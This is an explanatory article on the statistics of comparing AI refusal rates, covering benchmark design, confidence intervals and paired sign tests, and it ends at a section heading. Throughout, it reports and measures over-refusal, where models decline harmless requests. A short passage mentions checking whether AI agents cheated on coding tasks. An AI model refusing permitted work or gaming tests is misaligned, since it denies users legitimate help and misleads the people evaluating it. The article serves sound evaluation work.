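# Comparing refusal rates of AI systems: Wilson intervals, sign tests on paired prompts, and controls for response length

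## What a comparison of refusal rates measures

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines to do what a user asked. Developers train models to refuse requests that could help someone cause serious harm, but this training can also lead models to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Safety benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test prompts, measure both tendencies using the refusal rate. This is the share of prompts in a stated set for which the evaluator labelled the system's response a refusal.

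People compare refusal rates to choose between products, or to check whether a new version has become more cautious or a change of wording causes refusals. A gap between two rates may reflect a lasting difference in behaviour, chance variation in the prompts and responses the evaluator sampled, or labelling that was more accurate for one system than for the other.

### From prompt to rate

To measure a refusal rate, an evaluator sends a set of prompts to a system, labels each response, and divides the number of refusals by the number of prompts. The system includes the trained model, the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), the sampling settings and any filters that the operator has switched on. Each response is a sample, because a language model usually picks each next piece of text at random, with probabilities that depend on what came before. The same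 prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one run and an answer on another. The judge that labels the responses may be a phrase-matching rule, a classifier, another language model or a person.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes all these steps for a test of 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design. Every model received the same short system prompt. The evaluators collected five responses to each prompt, or 705 per model, at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the choice of text is). Three language models judged each response, and the evaluators used the majority label, or the most restrictive label if all three disagreed. Refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models.

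A change at any step can move the rate. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran Meta's Llama 2 on 250 harmless prompts with and without its original system prompt. The model fully refused 38% of the prompts with the system prompt and 14% without it. The trained model was the same in both runs, so Llama 2 has no single refusal rate. The rate also depends on whether partial refusals count, since they made up a further 21.6% of responses with the system prompt and 15.6% without it. Developers now tend to state the configuration they tested. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is the safety document a developer publishes with a model) reports results for the bare model and for the model with the consumer product's system prompt, both without the extra safeguards that run in production.

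### Harmful and benign prompts

Evaluators want a system to refuse harmful prompts and answer benign ones. A system that does both is well calibrated in this sense, so a test of calibration needs both sets of prompts. Refusing a benign prompt is an error known as over-refusal.

XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The safe prompts use the vocabulary of dangerous requests, such as questions about killing a Python process or building a weapon in Minecraft. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the creation of such prompts. They had one language model write toxic requests and rewrite them into harmless prompts likely to trigger a refusal, then kept those that a panel of three other models voted safe. *OR-Bench* has 80,000 benign prompts, a harder subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts to detect systems that answer everything. Across the 32 models tested,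 the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89, so most of the models that looked safer also refused more legitimate requests. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the correlation may not hold for current ones, but it shows that a high refusal rate reveals little by itself.

Pooling the two sets into one rate makes the problem worse. The counts below come from the full refusals Röttger and colleagues found for two systems, with a hypothetical perfect system added for comparison.

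| System | Refused, of 250 benign | Refused, of 200 harmful | Pooled refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B with a safety prompt | 24 | 175 | 44.2% |
| GPT-4 | 16 | 195 | 46.9% |
| Perfect system | 0 | 200 | 44.4% |

GPT-4 made fewer errors than the Mistral model on both the benign and the harmful prompts. But GPT-4 looks too strict on the pooled refusal rate, while the Mistral model's rate almost exactly matches that of a perfect system. This is because the Mistral model wrongly refused 24 benign prompts and failed to refuse 25 harmful ones, and these errors almost cancel in the pooled count.

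Counting correct decisions instead of refusals stops the two kinds of error from cancelling, but still hides which kind a system makes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page gives such scores for each model on 150 benign and 150 toxic prompts. Claude 2.1 and Llama-2-70b both score 0.50, which a system would get by refusing everything or by answering everything. Only separate refusal rates for benign and toxic prompts can distinguish these cases. Cui and colleagues found that Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard benign prompts and Llama-2-70b refused 96.0%.

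If a single number is unavoidable, the difference between the refusal rates on harmful and benign prompts, known as Youden's J, is a better one. It is 0.911 for GPT-4 in the table and 0.779 for the Mistral model. Weidener and colleagues used J to compare refusals across levels of biological risk, and Grok 4.20 had the highest value, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. J gives the two kinds of error equal weight, which not everyone will accept. Röttger and colleagues think it reasonable in many applications to tolerate some over-refusal in exchange for a much safer model. Reporting both rates lets readers weigh the errors themselves, and large developers have moved to doing this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones.

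### Two paired designs

If two systems answer different prompts, a gap between their refusal rates may only mean that one had easier prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to exams, where a score of 60% on last year's exam may be no better than 50% on this year's. The same ten-point gap would be stronger evidence of a real difference if both candidates had taken the same exam.

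Evaluators can pair refusal data in two ways. They can give the same prompts to two or more systems, as Cui and colleagues did with 32 systems, so that each prompt yields one label per system. Or they can give one system two or more versions of each prompt. XSTest's unsafe prompts are minimal edits of its safe ones ("kill a person" against "kill a Python process"), and RefusalBench has 47 sets of three prompts in which the task stays the same while the target protein changes from harmless to potentially dangerous. In XSTest, the 100 safe prompts on discrimination and privacy share 50 unsafe contrasts, so they do not form 100 separate pairs.

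The informative pairs are the discordant ones, in which one response is a refusal and the other is not. The meaning of a discordant pair depends on the design. If two systems receive the same benign prompt and only one refuses, that system made an error the other avoided. If a system receives both halves of an XSTest contrast and refuses only the unsafe half, it did what a well-calibrated system should do. If it receives two paraphrases of one harmless request and refuses only one, it is inconsistent.

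The calculations use an invented example. Two systems, A and B, each respond once to the same 200 benign prompts, and a judge labels each response as a refusal or an answer.

| | B refuses | B answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| **A answers** | 4 | 172 | 176 |
| **Total** | 14 | 186 | 200 |

System A refused 24 of 200 prompts (12%), and system B refused 14 of 200 (7%). Every prompt is benign, so every refusal is an error, and A made more of them. We can't tell from the table which system is better calibrated, because it contains no harmful prompts, and A may well do better on those.

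The gap of 5 percentage points, (14 − 4)/200, comes entirely from the 18 discordant pairs. The 10 prompts that both systems refused and the 172 that both answered cancel out. An evaluator who publishes only the two rates omits the pairing information, and readers can't reconstruct the table without it. If all of B's refusals had fallen on prompts that A also refused, the rates would still be 12% and 7%, but there would be only 10 discordant pairs, and A would be the one that refused in each.

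### Three questions that one table may answer

Suppose first that only these 200 prompts matter, perhaps because they are the complete list of questions that a help desk has approved for its chatbot. The prompts are then fixed, so apart from labelling, chance enters only through the sampled responses. If the same prompts were run again, A might refuse 22 or 27 of them. Wang calls this variation prediction noise, and argues that it accounts for all the uncertainty only when we care about those specific questions, as in a driving test whose questions are public.

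Usually the 200 prompts are meant to represent others like them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions. On that view, a different 200 prompts would have given a different rate, even if each system always treated the same prompt the same way. Wang illustrates this with 100 true-or-false questions, of which one model gets 50 right and another 52. Even if neither model ever changes an answer, the random choice of questions gives each score a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of 2 is no sign that one model is better.

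The two sources of chance add up. Let *p* be the probability that a system refuses a given prompt, a number that differs from prompt to prompt. For one response to one randomly chosen prompt,

total variance = variance of *p* across prompts + average of *p*(1 − *p*).

Wang calls the variance of *p* data noise and the average of *p*(1 − *p*) prediction noise. Suppose one system always refuses the same 12% of prompts and never refuses the rest, while another refuses each prompt with a probability of 12%. An evaluator who collects one response per prompt cannot tell them apart. If the evaluator reruns the same prompts, the first system's refusal count stays the same, while the second's varies. With new prompts from the same source, both counts vary equally.

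*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a technical publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) summarised in its *New Report* announcement, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. When NIST applied this distinction to 22 models, generalized accuracy was the more uncertain of the two, and some pairs of models differed clearly on the fixed benchmark but not in general. The usual textbook formula for uncertainty was valid for generalized accuracy but overstated the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy. The same distinction applies to refusal rates, and readers cannot interpret the error bars unless the evaluator says whether they describe the fixed set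 of prompts or the wider universe of similar prompts.

Most readers want to know how often a system will refuse in ordinary use, but the way the benchmark was built makes this hard to estimate from its refusal rates. Cui and colleagues built the hard subset from safe prompts that several of the largest or newest models had refused, so refusal rates on it are high. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard subset and 73% of the full set of 80,000 prompts, though the labelling method also differed. They recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use, but even that set consists of prompts that a model wrote to provoke refusals. OpenAI says that error rates on the challenging prompts in its GPT-6 Astra evaluations are "not representative of average production traffic."

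The mix of prompts can change the size of the gap between two models' refusal rates as well as the rates themselves. In XSTest, 13 of GPT-4's 16 full refusals of safe prompts came from one of ten prompt types, questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Röttger and colleagues call such prompts contrived and unlikely to come up in practice. Without that type, GPT-4's rate falls from 6.4% to 1.3%, while the Mistral model's rises from 9.6% to 9.8%, so the gap grows from about 3 points to more than 8. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not reveal this problem, because it depends on what people ask in practice, and evidence on that has to come from outside the benchmark.

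### Draws, intervals and p-values

A draw is the full set of prompts, wording, sampled responses, settings and labels that an evaluation happened to use. The table for A and B is one draw. Statistical statements about it describe what would happen over many draws, so their meaning depends on what the analyst assumes would change between draws. If only the responses change, the statements apply to these 200 prompts, but if each draw also uses new prompts of the same kind, they apply to prompts of that kind in general.

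A confidence interval is a range, calculated from the data, of true values reasonably compatible with them. A 95% interval comes from a method designed to produce intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time over many repeated studies. The 95% describes the method, because any single interval either contains the true value or does not. The percentage the method actually achieves is its coverage, which can fall well below 95% when the method assumes something false.

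A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions are true. The null hypothesis is usually that the two systems have the same true refusal rate. In that case, a small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. A p-value is not the probability that the systems have the same refusal rate, and it does not measure how large or important the difference is.

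Both tools assume that the 200 prompts in the example are independent draws from a larger supply of benign prompts, meaning that drawing one prompt does not affect which others are drawn. Real prompt sets often break this assumption, for instance by including several paraphrases of one request.

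## Confidence intervals for a single refusal rate

Statisticians have several ways to calculate a confidence interval from a count of refusals, such as system A's 24 out of 200 in the running example. They give similar intervals when the rate is moderate and n is large, but very different ones when refusals are very rare or almost universal. Refusal rates in safety evaluations are often near those extremes, because a well-calibrated system should refuse almost no benign prompts and almost every harmful one.

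All the methods below assume that the number of refusals follows a binomial distribution, meaning that the *n* responses are independent and each is a refusal with the same probability *p*, the true refusal rate. They produce within-draw intervals, which treat the prompts in one draw as independent and everything else about the evaluation as fixed. A later section covers results that are not independent.

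### The Wald interval

Most introductory textbooks teach the Wald interval. It starts from the observed rate *p̂* (refusals divided by *n*) and extends a fixed number of standard errors in each direction:

*p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The square root estimates the standard error, which is the standard deviation of *p̂* over many repeated evaluations. The factor of 1.96 is used because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. The interval runs from 7.5% to 16.5% for system A and from 3.5% to 10.5% for system B, which refused 14 of the 200 prompts.

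The formula fails when a system refuses nothing, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Suppose the true refusal rate is 2% and the evaluator runs 50 prompts. The chance of seeing no refusals is 0.98⁵⁰, or 0.364, so a nominal 95% interval misses the true rate at least 36% of the time. With one refusal in 50, the interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, which includes impossible negative rates.

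Both problems turn up in real evaluations. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) calculated Wald intervals for language models on a 20-question tool-use benchmark. Some had no width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%. Zero counts also occur in larger samples. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for cheating in coding tasks that AI agents had passed, and confirmed none in the 96 tasks they compared for GPT-6 Astra. They plotted Wilson intervals, which for 0 of 96 give an upper limit of 3.8%, whereas a Wald interval would have implied that the model never cheats.

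The Wald interval can also have poor coverage at moderate rates. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives its exact coverage for many combinations of *n* and *p*. With 100 prompts, coverage is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6% but only 91.1% if it is 10.7%. More prompts do not always help. At a true rate of 20%, coverage is 94.6% with 30 prompts and 92.8% with 98. These jumps occur because refusals come in whole numbers. Each possible count has its own interval, and when a small change in *p* or *n* moves the true rate outside one of them, coverage drops by the full probability of that count.

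Textbooks usually say to use the Wald interval only if the expected numbers of refusals and answers are both at least 5, or at least 10. An evaluator can't check this rule, because it depends on the unknown true rate, and meeting it doesn't guarantee good coverage. With 40 prompts and a true rate of 50%, both expected numbers are 20, but Brown and colleagues found coverage of 91.9%. In large samples with at least 5 expected refusals, the Wald interval's coverage can still fall to 87.0%, compared with a minimum of 93.6% for the Wilson interval.

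### Deriving the Wilson interval

The Wald interval is inaccurate mainly because it estimates the standard error from the observed rate *p̂*. The standard error of *p̂* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which depends on the true rate *p*. The Wilson interval, which Brown and colleagues trace to a 1927 paper by E. B. Wilson, uses the correct standard error for each candidate value of *p*.

The derivation begins with the score test, a check on whether one candidate value is compatible with the data. The test divides the gap between *p̂* and *p* by the standard error that would apply if *p* were true, and rejects *p* if the gap is more than *z* standard errors:

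|*p̂* − *p*| / √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) > *z*.

The Wilson interval for system A contains every candidate refusal rate that the test does not reject, given the observed rate of 12%. A candidate of 8% is 4 percentage points below the observed rate. The standard error at 8% is 1.92 points, so the gap is 2.09 standard errors and the test rejects 8%. At 9%, the gap is 3 points and the standard error is 2.02 points, so the gap is 1.48 standard errors and the test does not reject 9%. Constructing an interval this way is called inverting the test.

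Algebra makes it unnecessary to try the values one at a time. The survivors satisfy (*p̂* − *p*)² ≤ *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Multiplying by *n* and collecting the powers of *p* gives

(*n* + *z*²)*p*² − (2*np̂* + *z*²)*p* + *np̂*² ≤ 0.

The left side is a quadratic that opens upwards, so the inequality holds between its two roots. The quadratic formula gives the roots as the centre plus or minus the half-width, where

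centre = (*np̂* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²),

half-width = *z*√(*np̂*(1 − *p̂*) + *z*²/4) / (*n* + *z*²).

For system A, *np̂* is 24 and *z*² is 3.84. The centre is 25.92/203.84, or 12.7%, and the half-width is 4.5 points, so the interval runs from 8.2% to 17.2%. For system B, the centre is 7.8% and the half-width is 3.6 points, which gives 4.2% to 11.4%. Because the intervals ignore the pairing of the prompts, their overlap does not show whether the systems differ.

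The Wilson interval's centre is closer to one half than the observed rate is. It equals the rate an evaluator would get after adding 1.92 imaginary refusals and 1.92 imaginary answers to the data. With 200 prompts, this moves A's centre only from 12% to 12.7%, but with 20 prompts the imaginary results would make up 16% of the total. The centre shifts because the standard error grows as *p* approaches one half. A candidate rate above 12% has a larger standard error than one equally far below it, so the test is less likely to reject it. A's interval therefore extends 5.2 points above the observed rate and only 3.8 points below.

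When there are no refusals, the centre and half-width are equal, so the interval runs from 0 to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). For 0 of 100 the upper limit is 3.84/103.84, or 3.7%. When a system refuses every prompt, the lower limit is *n*/(*n* + *z*²), which for 100 of 100 is 96.3%.

Weidener and colleagues used Wilson intervals in this way to check their benchmark. They wrote 15 harmful prompts that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time, and collected five responses to each from every model. Seven models refused all 75 times, for an interval of 95.1% to 100%. Even if all 75 responses were independent, the test was barely large enough, because a model that always refuses needs at least 73 responses for its lower limit to reach 95%. Weidener and colleagues placed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the same top group, with 72 refusals (96%). Its interval runs from 88.9% to 98.6%, so the data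 do not show that it meets the 95% standard.

### Other intervals

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, replaces the normal approximation with exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the value of *p* that gives a 2.5% chance of at least as many refusals as were observed, and its upper limit is the value that gives a 2.5% chance of at most that many. If the system refuses no prompts, the lower limit is 0, and if it refuses all of them, the upper limit is 100%. Many authors call this interval "exact". Its coverage is never below 95% if the binomial assumptions hold, but is often well above.

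Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate Is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, argued for approximate methods. Their interval adds equal numbers of imaginary refusals and answers to the data, then applies the Wald formula to the enlarged counts. For a 95% interval, they rounded the number of each from 1.92 to 2, so a student only has to remember to add two refusals and two answers. Without the rounding, the interval has the same centre as the Wilson interval and is never shorter.

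Bayesian methods start with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each refusal rate was before the evaluation, and update it with the data to obtain a posterior distribution. The middle 95% of the posterior is a 95% credible interval. Given the prior and the model, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval. Many people wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way. With *x* refusals, a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, gives the posterior Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1), a beta distribution. The Jeffreys prior puts slightly more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and gives Beta(*x* + ½, *n* − *x* + ½). Spreadsheets and statistical software can calculate the interval's limits.

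The table applies the six methods to the running example and to a system that refuses none of 100 prompts.

| 95% interval | A: 24 of 200 | B: 14 of 200 | 0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 7.5% to 16.5% | 3.5% to 10.5% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 8.2% to 17.2% | 4.2% to 11.4% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Agresti-Coull | 8.1% to 17.3% | 4.1% to 11.5% | 0% to 4.4% |
| Jeffreys | 8.0% to 17.0% | 4.1% to 11.2% | 0% to 2.5% |
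| Uniform prior | 8.2% to 17.2% | 4.2% to 11.4% | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 7.8% to 17.3% | 3.9% to 11.5% | 0% to 3.6% |

For systems A and B, the choice among the last five methods changes each limit by less than half a percentage point. The choice matters more for the system with no refusals, where the Jeffreys upper limit is 2.5% and the Agresti-Coull limit is 4.4%. (The Agresti-Coull formula also gives a negative lower limit here, which the table replaces with 0%.)

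Brown and colleagues compared the coverage and length of the Wald, Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Jeffreys intervals. Averaged over all true rates from 0 to 1, the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals had coverage very close to 95%, the Agresti-Coull interval had somewhat higher coverage, and the Wald interval had clearly lower coverage. Despite its lower coverage, the Wald interval was no shorter on average than the Wilson interval. The Agresti-Coull interval was noticeably longer in small samples, but the difference faded above about 30 observations. *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002) confirmed with large-sample formulas that the Agresti-Coull interval is the longest of the alternatives studied.

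"Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion" (2001) recommends the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40, and the Agresti-Coull interval for larger ones because it is easiest to explain. In a comment published with the article, Agresti and Coull said they preferred the Wilson interval for practical work and their own for elementary teaching. Evaluators already use software to run the prompts, so ease of hand calculation matters little to them, and there is a good case for using the Wilson interval by default at any sample size.

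Both Bayesian intervals need a correction at zero refusals. The uniform-prior interval for 0 of 100 starts at about 0.025%, and the intervals for higher counts start higher, so no result of the evaluation can produce an interval that contains a true rate below 0.025%. Setting the lower limit to 0 whenever there are no refusals solves this, and Brown and colleagues include that rule in their definition of the Jeffreys interval. The Jeffreys upper limit of 2.5% is also too low. A system with a true refusal rate of 2.5% would refuse none of 100 prompts about 8% of the time, which is more than the 2.5% chance of error that a 95% interval allows on each side. Brown and colleagues propose a modified Jeffreys interval that uses the Clopper-Pearson limit of 3.6% instead.

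### Guaranteed or average coverage

Statisticians disagree about whether a 95% interval must have at least 95% coverage for every possible true rate, or whether coverage can sometimes fall below 95% as long as it stays close. No ordinary method can achieve exactly 95% coverage for every true rate, because refusals come in whole numbers. The Clopper-Pearson interval meets the stricter standard, and the Wilson interval meets only the looser one.

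In comments published with the 2001 article by Brown and colleagues, several statisticians argued for intervals guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that most people would prefer an interval that contains the true rate more often than promised to one that contains it less often. They also disputed that this guarantee requires much longer intervals. A computer can search for shorter intervals that still meet the guarantee, and one such search produces the Blyth-Still-Casella interval. With 25 observations, it was on average shorter than the Wilson interval for true rates below 10% or above 90%, where many refusal rates lie.

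Brown and colleagues replied that most statistical models are only approximately true, so the coverage calculated from them is approximate too. They argued that a 95% interval's coverage should be as close to 95% as possible, and that guaranteeing at least 95% usually makes the interval longer. They pointed out that the intervals favoured by Corcoran and Mehta could be 8% to 10% longer on average than the Jeffreys or Wilson intervals at some true rates, which they did not consider negligible.

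If all true rates are equally likely, average coverage at *n* = 50 is 96.9% for the Clopper-Pearson interval and 90.1% for the Wald interval, according to a white paper from the statistical software company Minitab. Methodologists have often called exact intervals such as Clopper-Pearson too conservative, but Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, noted that practitioners still use them widely.

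The argument that models are only approximate is persuasive for refusal rates, because the Clopper-Pearson guarantee holds only if the responses are independent and the labels are correct, and benchmarks often fail on both counts. An interval that is slightly too wide under ideal conditions may still be too narrow for a benchmark full of paraphrases. But coverage averaged over all rates from 0% to 100% gives little weight to rates near 0%, which evaluators expect for benign prompts, so a method can have excellent average coverage and still have poor coverage at those rates.

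### Wilson coverage at very low rates

Weidener and colleagues chose Wilson intervals because the intervals' coverage stays close to 95% when proportions approach 0 or 1. This holds for most rates near the extremes, but coverage drops sharply in a narrow range of them.

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 prompts and the system refuses one. The Wilson interval is 0.177% to 5.4%. If the true rate is just under 0.177%, the intervals for one or more refusals all lie above it, and only the interval for no refusals contains it. Coverage is therefore the chance of no refusals, which is about 0.9982¹⁰⁰, or 84%. If the true rate is just above 0.177%, the interval for one refusal contains it too, and coverage jumps to almost 99%.

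Brown and colleagues showed that the dip in coverage occurs at every sample size, so a larger benchmark does not remove it. The dip occurs at a true refusal rate of about 0.1765/*n*, which is about 0.018% with 1,000 prompts, and coverage there approaches 83.8% as *n* grows.

The dip matters only to evaluators who rely on the lower limit. The misses all come from a lower limit that is too high, so the interval overstates how often the system refuses. The lower limit is therefore weak evidence that a system refuses at least 0.177% of benign prompts. The dip doesn't affect evaluators who use the upper limit to show that over-refusal is rare. For 0 refusals in 100 prompts, the Wilson upper limit is slightly more cautious than the Clopper-Pearson limit.

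The situation is reversed on harmful prompts. If a system refuses 99 of 100, the Wilson interval is 94.6% to 99.8%. A system with a true refusal rate of 99.85% would refuse 99 or fewer about 14% of the time, and each time the whole interval would fall below the true rate, understating the system's reliability.

An evaluator who needs a trustworthy lower limit after one or two refusals can use the Clopper-Pearson interval or a modified Wilson interval that Brown and colleagues propose. The modified version recalculates the lower limit for the smallest counts using the Poisson distribution, which approximates counts of rare events better than the normal distribution. For one refusal, the lower limit becomes 0.051/*n*, or about 0.05% with 100 prompts, compared with 0.177% for the unmodified Wilson interval. This removes the dip in coverage and leaves coverage slightly above 95% when the true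 refusal rate is near zero.

### One-sided bounds

Sometimes only one end of the interval matters. A company may want to know whether its chatbot could be refusing more than 3% of harmless questions, or a safety team may need an upper limit on how often a model answers harmful prompts. A two-sided 95% interval normally allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A one-sided 95% bound allows the whole 5% at the end that matters, which gives a tighter limit.

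The exact upper bound is the value of *p* at which the observed number of refusals or fewer would have a 5% chance. With no refusals, this means solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

For 0 of 100 the bound is 3.0%, compared with two-sided upper limits of 3.6% for the Clopper-Pearson interval and 3.7% for the Wilson interval. For 0 of 300 it is about 1%. The same formula works for failures to refuse, so if a system refuses all 300 harmful prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is also about 1%.

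Replacing 1.96 with the one-sided value, 1.645, in the Wilson formula gives an upper bound of 2.6% for 0 refusals in 100 prompts, which is too low. If the true rate were 2.65%, an evaluation of 100 prompts would find no refusals 6.8% of the time, so the bound would fall below the true rate more often than the intended 5%. Brown and colleagues explain that the two ends of a Wilson interval have errors in opposite directions, which largely cancel in a two-sided interval but cannot cancel when the evaluator uses only one end. The Jeffreys interval is more accurate at each end separately, although its upper limit at zero refusals needs the correction described above.

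The exact one-sided bound is better when the claim is about a maximum refusal rate, especially if a release decision depends on it, because guaranteed coverage then matters more than a slightly tighter limit. The evaluator should choose this bound before seeing the results. Someone who plans a two-sided interval but switches after finding no refusals gets a lower upper limit, but the total error rate can exceed 5% because the two-sided interval could also have been wrong at its lower end.

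### Sample size and the central limit theorem

The usual defence of the Wald interval is the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results is approximately normal. Miller, among others, has recommended CLT-based intervals for language-model evaluations. For yes-or-no outcomes, the CLT-based interval is the Wald interval.

Bowyer and colleagues tested how well these intervals work at the sizes of many specialised benchmarks. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 data sets at each of four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100), or 80,000 in total, and they repeated the whole exercise five times. They then calculated intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate.

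At *N* = 100, the 95% CLT intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse in smaller samples. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also had lower coverage than intended. The Wilson and uniform-prior intervals stayed close to the intended level at all four sample sizes, while the Clopper-Pearson interval was too wide.

The drop in coverage from 95% to 92.5% is an average over all true rates, and coverage is much lower when refusals are rare. With 100 prompts, the Wald interval's coverage is about 87% at a true refusal rate of 2% and about 63% at a true rate of 1%. Most of the misses come from evaluations that find no refusals. The interval will therefore do much worse than the simulated average on a benchmark of benign prompts that good systems rarely refuse. The simulation also favours the uniform-prior interval,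 because it draws true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by simulating models that they expected to do well or badly while keeping the uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals still generally had coverage at least as good as the CLT intervals, and often better.

Bowyer and colleagues agree that CLT methods are usually good enough when their assumptions hold, but see no reason to take the risk. The alternatives are just as easy to use (SciPy, a standard Python library, includes both the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals), perform no worse in large samples and do much better in small ones. An evaluator also can't easily tell in advance whether a sample is large enough for the CLT. The full title of their paper warns against the CLT with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", and they say they chose the vague wording to avoid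 suggesting a fixed threshold.

Exact calculations by Brown and colleagues show that at a true refusal rate of 0.5%, the coverage of the Wald interval falls from 94.5% with 591 prompts to 79.2% with 592. The extra prompt makes the interval for a single refusal just short enough to exclude 0.5%, and a single refusal is a common result at that rate. Coverage recovers and drops again several times as more prompts are added, and it is still only 89.8% with 1,876. Even a couple of thousand prompts may therefore be too few for the Wald interval if refusals are rare.

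## Comparing two systems on the same prompts

In the running example, system A refused 12% of 200 benign prompts and system B refused 7%. An exact test that uses the pairing gives a p-value of 0.031, below the conventional threshold of 0.05, even though the Wilson intervals overlap (8.2% to 17.2% for A and 4.2% to 11.4% for B). People often conclude that two systems do not differ if their intervals overlap, which here would contradict the paired test.

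### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Requiring that the two confidence intervals not overlap would be too strict a test even if the systems had answered different prompts. Suppose both rates have the same standard error, *s*. Their 95% Wald intervals overlap unless the rates are at least 2 × 1.96*s*, or 3.92*s*, apart. But the errors in two independent rates partly cancel, so the standard error of the difference is √(*s*² + *s*²), or 1.41*s*, and a gap of 2.77*s* is significant at the 5% level. Requiring no overlap therefore amounts to using a significance threshold of about 0.006 instead of 0.05. *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* (2026), which reports Wilson intervals for several models on one exam, warns against treating overlap as a formal comparison.

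The usual test for independent samples avoids this mistake but is still wrong for A and B, because it treats their prompts as two separate samples. It divides the 5-point gap by the standard error of the difference, 2.92 points, to give *z* = 1.71 and a p-value of 0.087.

Some prompts tend to provoke a refusal from any system. If a draw happens to contain many of them, both rates go up and the gap between them changes little. Miller expresses this as a covariance term that reduces the variance of the difference:

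variance of the difference = (variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance)/*n*.

For refusals, the covariance is the share of prompts that both systems refused minus the product of their refusal rates, or 0.05 − 0.12 × 0.07 = 0.0416. Including it cuts the standard error from 2.92 to 2.09 points. An evaluator who gave each system different prompts would need about 390 per system to get the same precision. Miller calls the gain "free" because evaluators usually run every model on the same questions.

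The two published rates are not enough to calculate the result of a paired test. On 200 prompts, rates of 12% for A and 7% for B would give a p-value of 0.002 if A had also refused every prompt that B refused (a split of 10 to 0), but 0.14 if the two systems had never refused the same prompt (24 to 14).

### The sign test

Let *a* be the probability that only A refuses a randomly chosen prompt, *b* the probability that only B does, and *c* the probability that both do. A's true refusal rate is *a* + *c* and B's is *b* + *c*, so the rates are equal exactly when *a* = *b*. Under the null hypothesis of equal rates, a discordant pair is equally likely to be a refusal by A alone or by B alone.

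With *m* discordant pairs, the chance that exactly *k* of them are refusals by B alone is the number of ways to choose *k* pairs from *m*, divided by 2ᵐ. The running example has 18 discordant pairs, of which A alone refused 14 and B alone refused 4. Eighteen tosses have 2¹⁸, or 262,144, equally likely sequences. The number of sequences with four or fewer refusals by B alone is

1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060 = 4,048,

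which is 1.54% of the total. A split just as lopsided in B's direction would have been equally surprising, so the two-sided p-value is twice this, or 0.031.

Statisticians call this the sign test because it uses only the sign of each paired difference. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is the same calculation as the exact McNemar test. The large-sample version of McNemar's test replaces the coin-toss probabilities with a normal approximation. It divides the difference between the discordant counts by the square root of their sum. Here that is 10/√18, or 2.36, which gives a p-value of 0.018.

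The sign test excludes prompts on which the systems agreed (concordant pairs), but these prompts count towards *n* in the estimated difference, (14 − 4)/*n*. If the same 18 discordant pairs had come from 2,000 prompts, the p-value would still be 0.031, but the difference would be 0.5 percentage points instead of 5. A report that gives a p-value from the sign test should therefore also include the estimated difference.

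### Exact or mid-p

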